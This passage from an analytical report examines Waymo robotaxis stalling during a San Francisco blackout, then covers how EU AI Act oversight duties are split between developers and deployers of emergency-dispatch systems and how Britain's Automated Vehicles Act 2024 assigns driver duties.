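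According to Waymo's filing, some traffic lights were out from noon, and the cars at first had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because power had failed at its own facilities. Around 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the remaining cars or call them back.

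The city's account, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also filed on behalf of the emergency services, starts earlier. It reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for more engines. Another stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Seventh Street. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A Waymo car also blocked Grant Avenue while crews were heading to a nearby fire, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

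Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

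Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also points out that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFMTA accepts that it can't use its records to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Still, it identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport.

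The city's main complaint was that it couldn't reach anyone at Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted the company's leadership directly. Waymo had already had a warning that its hotline could fail in an emergency. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers made five calls without effect, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

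Koopman told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives told the city that the company waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

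Koopman's criticism seems right, although the software and the management are hard to separate here. Waymo chose to have cars wait for confirmation, which required staff it didn't have. It could have refused new bookings at 5 p.m. and still let passengers finish their trips. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which suggests that a company has to start early because clearing a fleet off the streets takes time.

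Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. KQED reports that Waymo wouldn't say how many people it had added for surges or commit to building the fire department's "avoid the area" messages into its software.

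### How a queue can stop a fleet

The average number of remote workers busy at any moment is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, about as many as Waymo had in San Francisco according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The workload and staffing figures that follow are invented. On a normal day, each car sends a request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. This keeps about four people busy, and the company has 20 on shift. If the cars run into problems independently of one another, the chance that all 20 people are busy at a given moment is less than one in a million.

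When the power fails, each car starts sending ten requests an hour, and each request takes 60 seconds to answer because the junctions are chaotic. Keeping up would take about 167 people. The 20 on shift can answer only 1,200 of the 10,000 requests that come in each hour, so the backlog starts to grow by 8,800 an hour.

The queue of requests can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. Instead, most of the fleet stops. With 1,200 answers an hour shared among 1,000 cars, each car gets one every 50 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving, one being answered and 43 waiting. At any moment, about 120 cars are moving and 880 are standing in the road. If requests arrive at random, about 700 cars would be standing still within the first ten minutes.

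The staffing plan failed because it assumed that cars would have problems at different times. A thousand cars with the same software follow the same rule at dark junctions and need help from the same 20 people at once, whereas human drivers would each make their own judgment, sometimes a bad one. People trying to report the blocked roads then overload the hotline as well.

Fixing the dark-signal problem doesn't remove this risk, because other events also affect many cars at once. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked San Francisco traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. In November, Waymo paused service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

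### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to keep staff in reserve. Missy Cummings told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the example, the company would need 147 more people within minutes, about twice as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. It could borrow them from other cities in a local blackout, but this would be much harder if an earthquake affected several cities. Extra staff also can't help if the cars can't connect to them, and Axios reports that the San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Reserves work best for the difficult cases that remain after the company has reduced the number of requests.

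Sending fewer requests is cheaper. Twenty people could keep up with requests during the blackout if each car sent no more than 1.2 an hour, 88 percent fewer than in the example. But this removes a human check at dangerous junctions, so the company needs evidence that its cars can cross safely without one. Waymo told the city that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. By the arithmetic used for planted errors, a perfect record over 7,000 crossings is still compatible with about three crashes in the next 7,000. A remote worker confirmed some of those crossings, and these don't show how the cars would do without confirmation.

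A group instruction lets one person tell every car in an area that the traffic lights are out, instead of answering thousands of separate requests, but any mistake that person makes also reaches every car. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where cars should not follow the four-way stop rule. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A second person should therefore check the area's boundary before the instruction goes out. The instruction should expire after a set time, and cars should still request human help when someone is directing traffic.

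Smith also suggests giving staff a map of the whole traffic jam and the power to release particular cars first. Robotaxis in San Francisco blocked one another, so answering their requests in the order they arrived could leave the car at the front of a jam in the queue behind the cars it was blocking. Staff should release a car blocking an ambulance before any other.

Early withdrawal is the most reliable remedy when nobody understands the problem yet. If each car makes ten requests an hour, 20 people can support 120 cars, so the company would have to take about 880 off the road. It could start once requests have exceeded staff capacity for two minutes. Cars would take no new passengers, finish their trips where possible, and park away from junctions, fire stations and evacuation routes. A false alarm would lose the company some fares and leave some people without a ride, perhaps when buses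 aren't running either. Waiting too long leaves cars stuck at junctions, unable to park themselves. Zoox's letter describes a version of this approach, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre.

A company needs all four measures. It should send the group instruction and stop new bookings at the same time, because both take effect quickly and don't require hiring anyone. Each car also needs a rule stored on board for when it can't reach the company to get instructions or help from staff.

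Aviation and rail already limit traffic to what their staff and procedures can handle. Air traffic controllers train for a particular area, and traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground when too many would enter it at once. Pilots who lose radio contact follow a published procedure that the controllers also know. On most railways, signals keep a following train out of the section of track where another has stopped, but a robotaxi that stops in a junction has no such protection.

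Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between the company's remote assistants and aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight's progress, weather and mechanical condition throughout the journey. The roles do differ, because a remote assistant answers one question and moves on to another car. But somebody still has to watch the whole fleet and have the authority to stop it.

### What companies disclose about staffing

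All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo gave its number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet, which is enough to calculate an average ratio, yet it treated "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential in the same letter. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives again declined to give the ratio at the March hearing, and also declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic. Waymo also withheld the number of stops at first, but released it three weeks later.

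Companies have some reason for caution, because request rates reveal how good their software is. Figures from different companies may also not be comparable. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now. These figures are shares of the total, so the drop doesn't show whether the cars need help less often.

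An average ratio of workers to cars wouldn't show whether a company could cope with an emergency. The company in the example had one worker for every 50 cars, which was ample on a normal day but nowhere near enough in a blackout. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans in exercises with city agencies, and share the number, duration and location of vehicle stops. A city reviewing such a plan should also ask for the highest request rate the company has seen, how long each answer took at that time, and how many trained people could start work within ten minutes. With those figures, the city could repeat the staffing calculation for the company's actual fleet.

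## Assigning duties between developers and deployers before use

Waymo is both developer and deployer, so it was responsible for having enough remote staff for a blackout. An emergency agency that buys a call-ranking system, however, has to deal with several firms, and each may assume that another has tested the system on callers who whisper. The agency and the firms need to agree on who is responsible for what before the system is used.

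### Control, knowledge and cost

Three tests help decide who should have a duty: who can control the risk, who knows about it, and who can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that passes the third test the "cheapest cost avoider". A framework from ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software developers, assigns responsibility by knowledge of a risk and capacity to reduce it. This approach can benefit the group's members by moving duties from small firms to the large suppliers whose models they build on.

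The tests often give the same result. If a ranking program crashes whenever two calls arrive at once, the developer is the only one who can repair the fault, is best placed to discover it, and can fix it once for every customer.

The developer who controls a system may lack the local knowledge needed to notice its errors. Suppose people in one region describe a heart attack as "a tight harness", and the system ranks their calls low. The developer can change the ranking, but the local call-takers know what the phrase means. Retraining the system would cost the developer €90,000. Alternatively, each agency in the region could have someone review such calls, at a cost of €18,000 over three years. Reviews would be cheaper than retraining for four agencies (€72,000 in total) but more expensive for six (€108,000). No single agency can work out which option is cheaper, because it doesn't know how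 many others have the problem.

The knowledge test also gives firms a reason not to investigate, unless it covers what they could have found out with reasonable effort. And the supplier of a general-purpose language model may control the component that processed the phrase incorrectly but not know that anyone uses the model for emergency calls.

When the tests disagree, it usually helps to split the duty into tasks that each have an obvious owner. "Deal with dialects" has no obvious owner, but the agency can report the phrase, the developer can correct the ranking, and the agency can review the affected calls until the correction arrives.

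### Which systems are high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act divides duties in much this way, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. One way a system can fall into that category is by having a use that appears on a closed list. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry on emergencies, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set priorities for dispatching them. The list also includes safety components used in managing road traffic. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property.

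The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these categories to examples. Two web pages of draft examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, include the following:

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Identifies life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a call-taker, who decides | High-risk |
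| Recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | High-risk |
| Interprets flood risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | On the list, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Models how a wildfire may spread | Not high-risk |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals | Not high-risk |

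A small difference in design can determine whether a tool is high-risk. A tool that picks out keywords in a transcript is not high-risk, but one that listens for signs of a medical emergency and helps the call-taker judge its severity is. A vendor might make a keyword tool high-risk by having it show "not breathing" in red. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

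A ranking tool stays high-risk even if a call-taker makes every decision, because the European Commission classifies a system by what its developer intends it to do. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, which can exempt it. A developer who claims this exemption has to document the reasons and register the system, and can't claim it if the system profiles people. Splitting a ranking system into harmless-looking modules doesn't change its classification, because the Commission's guidelines treat the combination as one system.

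A European county that bought the canyon county's evacuation tool would probably find that it isn't legally high-risk, because it forecasts a fire and drafts a message but doesn't dispatch anyone. Yet a wrong evacuation order can endanger far more people than one misranked emergency call, so an agency shouldn't use the legal category to judge how much oversight a system needs.

### Why most vehicles fall under other law

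The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly could cause a collision. But the maker of a lane-assistance system doesn't owe the AI Act's usual duties. The Act's list of product laws, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, puts the EU's vehicle-approval regulations in a section to which little of the Act applies directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, Articles 14 and 26 on human oversight do not apply directly to these products. The EU expects its vehicle laws to include matching requirements "in due course".

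As a result, the program that controls the lights at a junction can be high-risk under the Act, while a robotaxi crossing that junction is regulated under vehicle law, which also has to settle who counts as its driver. Manufacturers therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules, but the AI-specific requirements apply to vehicles only once they are written into the vehicle rules.

### What the developer must do

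The Act calls the developer a provider. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Providers also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after it goes on sale. For a call-ranking system, good data would have to include calls on noisy lines and callers who speak other languages.

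Article 14 adds oversight to the design work. Some safeguards belong in the system itself, and the provider can identify others for the deployer to put in place. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
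- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The requirement about automation bias is the easiest to meet formally without reducing the bias. A developer could add an on-screen warning, but such prompts didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with an AI's help, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of their errors. A developer who takes the requirement seriously would test whether overseers catch planted errors and give the results to the deployer.

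### Does Article 14 rule out full autonomy?

In its review for the Commission, SAPEA interprets Article 14 as ruling out full autonomy for high-risk tasks. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says it requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that anyone be present. The two interpretations differ on whether a dispatch centre's software may reorder the queue by itself.

The wording of Article 14 mostly supports Bauer. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the amount of oversight depends partly on how autonomous the system is. The article also mentions a power to "reverse" an output, which makes sense only if the system can act first. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and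 border work. Lawmakers would hardly have needed this special rule if every high-risk system already required human approval.

But an override would not be enough if nobody were there to use it, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversee the system. Together, the two articles seem to allow either human monitoring or human approval, and to forbid running a high-risk system with no overseer. SAPEA is right if "full autonomy" means that nobody oversees the system, but not if it means acting without prior approval. The software could therefore reorder the queue, as long as a dispatcher has time to notice a bad ranking and can change it.

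Bauer cites the Commission's draft guidelines in support, as showing that a system stays in the high-risk category if the person added to it can't overturn its output. The guidelines are stricter than that, since the system stays in the category even if the person can. They also deal with classification, and mention Article 14 only to say that high-risk systems need human oversight, without specifying how much. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 too, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

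### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the five conditions that overseers need, this covers understanding and authority, and Article 14 covers information. Neither article mentions motive, and time is covered only if "support" includes it. A dispatcher who has a certificate and an override button but must meet a target for calls closed per hour could satisfy a careless reading of Article 26 and still catch very few errors.

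Proving that human oversight works is also difficult. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations tend to point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. Bauer argues that a regulator can see whether an agency assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. Exercises with planted errors would give an agency much better evidence than a chart.

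Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, make sure any input data they control suits the system's purpose, and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it endangers people, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the regulator. They must keep its logs, which matter most after an accident. A public agency may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register, and an employer must tell staff before introducing any high-risk system at work.

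The duty to inform people is poorly suited to emergencies. Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which seems to include anyone whose emergency call the software ranks. A recorded notice at the start of each call would take seconds that a caller may not have. Article 26 doesn't specify when or how to inform people, so an agency should ask its regulator whether a public notice is enough.

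The Act places these duties on organisations, not on individual dispatchers. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. One advantage of this gap is that an agency can't cite the Act to shift its duties onto its staff.

### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, integrator or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

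- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The last of these is the one an emergency agency is most likely to trigger by accident. Suppose a control room has a general-purpose chatbot for writing reports, and during a storm a supervisor starts using it to rank waiting calls. Even though nobody has written any code, the agency has arguably become the provider of a high-risk system, with the testing and documentation duties of that role.

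The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but has to help the new one. Since July 2026, this has meant handing over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency that ignores such a restriction still takes on the provider's duties, but isn't entitled to this help.

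Article 25 also requires a provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Breaking the rules on cooperation or written agreements can now lead to a fine.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than these roles suggest. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes between suppliers of general models, firms that adapt them, integrators and deployers. Article 25 does not set out separate duties for integrators, so a firm that connects a ranking system to the phone network may be a supplier on one contract and, if it sells the result under its own name, the provider on the next.

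### The new dates and the dispute over them

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending regulation delayed the duties for listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in products covered by EU product law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, deployers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. Lawmakers weakened this duty at the same time, so it no longer requires deployers to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

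The critics object mainly to the delay's effect on older systems. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system launched before then could stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the delay gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

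There was good reason to postpone the August 2026 start. The technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley, and neither were many national authorities, according to the regulation. But that doesn't explain why a system launched in the extra 16 months should remain exempt afterwards. Lawmakers could have postponed the start and still set a date by which every existing system had to comply.

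Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design never changes. That date appears in the article on systems already on the market, although Cooley's summary presents it as the deadline for all such systems. A fire service that buys a newly launched ranking system in 2028 therefore shouldn't count on having until 2030. The lasting gap is in the private sector, where a ranking system made for private ambulance companies and put on sale before December 2027 has no such deadline.

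### The voluntary route

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 14 and 26, so the canyon county might use the AI Risk Management Framework instead. The framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it documents who is responsible for what, defines and assesses its human oversight, plans for failures in other firms' products, and makes sure somebody can switch the system off.

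The framework isn't limited to a fixed list of uses, so it applies to both the evacuation tool and a call-ranking system, and an agency can start using it today. Its weakness is that each organisation decides for itself which duties it has. A developer and an agency could both follow the framework while each believed the other had measured the error rate, and neither would be fined. It binds them to each other only if they write it into a contract.

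### What to put in the contract

Four terms deal with preventing harm:

- **Permitted use.** The contract should name ranking emergency calls as a use that the developer supports. Without this, the agency may be relying on a product for something its developer has never tested.
- **Error disclosure.** When one customer finds a serious error, the developer should warn the others within a few days. Otherwise, each agency learns only from its own callers.
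- **Update notices.** The agency should get new test results before the ranking changes, and the right to postpone the update. Urgent security repairs can be an exception.
- **Access to logs.** The agency should be able to export the record of every ranking and every override, even after the contract ends.

The other two terms deal with money. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits what a party has to pay in total. They need reading together. Suppose an agency pays €40,000 a year for a system whose contract includes an indemnity but caps liability at one year's fees. If a misranked call costs the agency €2 million, it recovers 2 percent of its loss. (These terms divide the cost between the firms and the agency, and don't generally decide what an injured caller can claim.)

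A promise to pay also has less value if the failure is hard to prove. In Bauer's model, a customer breaks even on average only if

promised payment ≥ loss ÷ probability of proving the failure

For a €2 million loss that the agency could prove half the time, the payment would have to be €4 million. If access to the logs raised the chance of proof to 80 percent, €2.5 million would be enough. Bauer's model suggests that courts in the United States and Austria would enforce no more than the actual loss, so an agency there couldn't make up for poor evidence by negotiating a larger payment. The model uses assumed values rather than a study of cases, but it supports negotiating access to the logs before the indemnity.

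Small agencies are in a weak position to negotiate these terms. Many have at most one full-time employee, so they are unlikely to have a contract lawyer on staff. The vendor has a standard contract and knows which errors other customers have reported. Threatening to leave gives a county little leverage because its fee is small, and leaving may be impractical if only one product works with its existing dispatch software.

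Buying together would help agencies negotiate. Forty counties that each pay €40,000 a year could offer a single contract worth €1.6 million annually, and could share a lawyer and a set of test calls. The EU's AI Office may publish free model terms, but Article 25 provides for them only in contracts between a provider and its suppliers, so an agency buying a finished system would still have to write its own or borrow another agency's. If it can win only two terms, error disclosure and access to logs are the best choices, because they put little burden on an honest vendor and the agency has no other way to get the information.

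### A duty table for a dispatch system

Suppose a developer builds a call-ranking system on another company's general-purpose language model and sells it under its own name. An integrator connects the system to an emergency agency's phone and mapping systems for dispatchers to use. Each duty below has one owner, who is responsible for getting it done even when others help.

| Duty | Owner | Could the dispatcher fairly take it on? |
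|---|---|---|
| Disclose the language model's known weaknesses and announce changes to it | Model supplier | No. The dispatcher has no access to the model. |
| Measure how often the system ranks emergencies too low, before sale and after every update | Developer | No. One person's calls include too few errors. |
| Build a screen where the dispatcher can change a ranking in one step | Developer | No |
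| Correct reported errors and warn other customers | Developer | No |
| Make sure that each call's text, time and location reach the ranking system | Integrator | No. The screen may look normal when data is missing. |
| Make the queue return to its ordinary order when a connection fails | Integrator | No, but dispatchers should practise working that way. |
| Test the system on local calls and decide whether to use it | Agency | No |
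| Provide enough trained dispatchers for a storm | Agency | No |
| Set the longest wait before somebody phones a caller back | Agency | No. This weighs some callers' safety against others'. |
| Watch error rates and suspend the system if they rise | Agency | No, but any dispatcher should be able to stop it in an emergency. |
| Change a ranking when the call gives a reason to | Dispatcher | Yes, with enough time and authority |
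| Report rankings that look wrong | Dispatcher | Yes, if it takes a few seconds |

A contract or staff manual can undo this division with one sentence, such as "the user is responsible for verifying all outputs". If 60 calls come in an hour and checking each ranking takes 45 seconds, a dispatcher would spend three-quarters of the shift on checks. The sentence also fails the other two tests, because the dispatcher doesn't know the system's error rate and can't verify outputs with less effort than the developer would need to improve them. An agency should replace it with the two duties that a dispatcher can carry out.

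The table is most useful when something changes. Suppose the model supplier tells the developer that it plans to release a new version. The developer runs the recorded test calls again and finds that the new version gives callers with slurred speech lower priority, as if they were drunk, although some are having strokes. The developer keeps the old version in use until it has fixed the problem, and the agency then tests the update on its own calls before accepting it. If the supplier had changed the model without notice, stroke patients would have been moved down the queue, and nothing on the dispatchers' screens would have shown that the model had changed.

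## Assigning the driver's legal duties when a vehicle drives itself

An agency and its suppliers can divide most of the duties for a dispatch system by contract, but traffic law has long assigned nearly all duties on the road to the driver. The driver must keep to the speed limit, obey signals, have insurance, make sure children wear seat belts, and stop after a crash. This worked because one person could do all of it. Software can keep to the speed limit, but it can't buckle a child's seat belt, and fining it would achieve nothing. When a vehicle drives itself, lawmakers have to decide which duties stay with the person inside, which pass to a company, and who is responsible while one takes over from the other.

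### Britain's three roles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the fullest attempt to divide these duties, although much of it depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make. It starts with a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if it can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The government applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car may pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre. Level 2 cars fail everywhere, because their drivers have to watch the road. A robotaxi that needed a remote worker to watch it continuously would also fail, but one that occasionally sends remote workers a request for guidance, as Waymo's cars do, could apparently pass.

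The safety standard is at least that of a careful and competent human driver, which is the benchmark Koopman prefers to the average driver. The Act then divides the driver's duties among three parties:

- The *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It will typically be the carmaker or the software developer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. Every authorised vehicle must have one, and a public register will name it.
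- The *licensed operator* oversees journeys with nobody in charge, and has to detect and respond to problems during them.
- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving, because an authorised feature is. This person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, but otherwise counts as its driver.

| Duty | With a user-in-charge | With nobody in charge |
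|---|---|---|
| Speed, signals and steering | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity |
| Taking over on request | User-in-charge | Nobody; the operator handles problems |
| Insurance and roadworthiness | User-in-charge | Operator, under regulations still to come |
| Children's seat belts | User-in-charge | Unclear |
| Stopping and reporting after a crash | User-in-charge | Probably the operator, under regulations still to come |

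If a self-driving vehicle does something that would be an offence with a person in control, it counts as a "traffic infraction" rather than a crime by the self-driving entity. The government can then fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The entity does commit a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and its managers can be liable as well. Anyone who uses a vehicle with nobody in control and no licensed operator also commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

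Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the user's immunity extends to loss and damage, but the section that creates it mentions only offences. Under a separate rule on compensation, the vehicle's insurer pays first.

### Handing control back

A car with a user-in-charge may issue a "transition demand", which tells that person to take control within a set period. The Act doesn't fix the number of seconds. It requires regulations to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

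- anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the period ends;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The last requirement is needed because some drivers will miss any practical deadline.

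The user loses the immunity when the period ends, unless the harm happens because the car failed to cope safely with an unanswered demand. A user who does take over also has some protection. For example, if the car hands over control too close to a stopped lorry and a crash results, the user commits no offence if they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that position.

Immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or an illegally parked car that the user has chosen to leave. It also doesn't cover a user who tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised operating limits, or who knows that someone else has. The user must be fit to drive and stay awake, and may not use a handheld phone. Engaging the feature in an obviously dangerous car, such as one with a badly damaged wheel, is a separate offence.

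The rules on proof could matter as much as the exceptions. A user who claims immunity in court has to prove that the feature was engaged and that no transition period had run out. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. Because immunity can depend on whether a camera photographed the car one second before or after the transition period ended, users need a quick way to get accurate, time-stamped records from a company that may itself be at fault. The Act lets ministers make rules on sharing data, but doesn't itself give users a right to these records.

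### One trip under the British rules

Suppose a parent is travelling on a motorway with a nine-year-old in the back seat. The parent has turned on an authorised motorway self-driving feature and is reading a newspaper. The child has unbuckled the seat belt to reach a bag.

Roadworks have lowered the speed limit to 50 mph, and the car passes a camera at 62. The parent commits no offence, provided they can prove that the feature was engaged. The self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the infraction. The right outcome is less clear if the roads authority published the wrong limit and the car followed it. The speeding still counts as an infraction, because the definition does not depend on what a driver would have known, but the regulator may decide not to penalise the entity.

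The unbelted child is the clearest of the four events. The parent is responsible, because wearing a seat belt has nothing to do with how the car drives and so the immunity doesn't apply.

Two miles later, the car approaches a lane closure that it can't handle and issues a transition demand. The parent doesn't look up. The entity is responsible for the driving until the transition period ends. After that, the parent can be prosecuted as a driver. But if the car swerves into the cones, the parent is probably immune, because the entity had to prepare the car for a driver who doesn't respond. The parent is also immune if a faulty speaker made the demand inaudible, since only a demand that meets the requirements can end the immunity.

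The car brakes gently and stops in the only open lane, blocking a fire engine on its way to a crash. Responsibility depends on whether stopping there counts as coping safely. If it does, the parent may be held responsible for the obstruction because they failed to take over. If the regulations require the car to reach a refuge area where there is one, the entity has breached them and the parent is immune. Ministers should settle this before they authorise such cars, because a stop that is safe for the people in the car can be dangerous for somebody waiting for the fire engine.

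In a robotaxi with nobody in charge, the entity is still responsible for the speeding, and there is nobody to receive a transition demand. But a parent riding as a passenger isn't the driver, and the Act doesn't assign responsibility for the child's belt to anyone else. Operator regulations or permit conditions could assign it.

If the robotaxi blocks the fire engine, the entity is responsible for the software that stopped the car in a bad place, and the operator is responsible for getting the car moved. These duties overlap when a car stops, sends a query to the operator's staff and waits many minutes for a reply, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. The entity designed the car to wait, and the operator decided how many people would be there to answer. One company may hold both roles, but if two companies do, each will have a reason to blame the other, so they should agree in advance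 how long a car may wait and what it does next.

### Does immunity make people careless?

Fear of prosecution gives drivers a reason to pay attention, and immunity removes that reason. The user-in-charge may be the only person who could prevent a crash when the software misreads a junction. The Act appears to protect even a user who looks up, sees the car heading for a cyclist and does nothing, because the immunity depends on whether the vehicle is driving itself, not on what the user noticed.

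People can't supervise a car they have been told they needn't watch. Attention fades when little happens, as Bainbridge pointed out, and the threat of punishment doesn't change that. A car that is safe only when someone watches it should fail the self-driving test. If a car passes, prosecuting its user for the car's mistakes would punish them for relying on a promise the government had checked.

The user who sees the cyclist is a harder case. Parliament did not make an exception for users who notice a danger and ignore it. Such an exception would require courts to work out after each crash whether the user was looking, and would make reading a newspaper legally safer than glancing at the road. That is a good reason not to have one, even though some indefensible behaviour goes unpunished. The Act also makes it less risky to help, because a user who takes control at the last moment is judged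 by what a careful driver could have done at that point.

The objection is stronger when the car signals the user to take over, since a user who has stopped paying attention may miss the signal. The Act reserves the threat of prosecution for this moment. It is not yet known whether that threat makes people respond faster, and Britain will have little evidence of its own until people use authorised cars on its roads.

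### Restricting the word "self-driving"

Immunity creates another danger for drivers who don't have it. Someone who believes a Level 2 car drives itself may stop watching the road, yet remains legally responsible for everything the car does. Britain addresses this by restricting how companies describe such cars.

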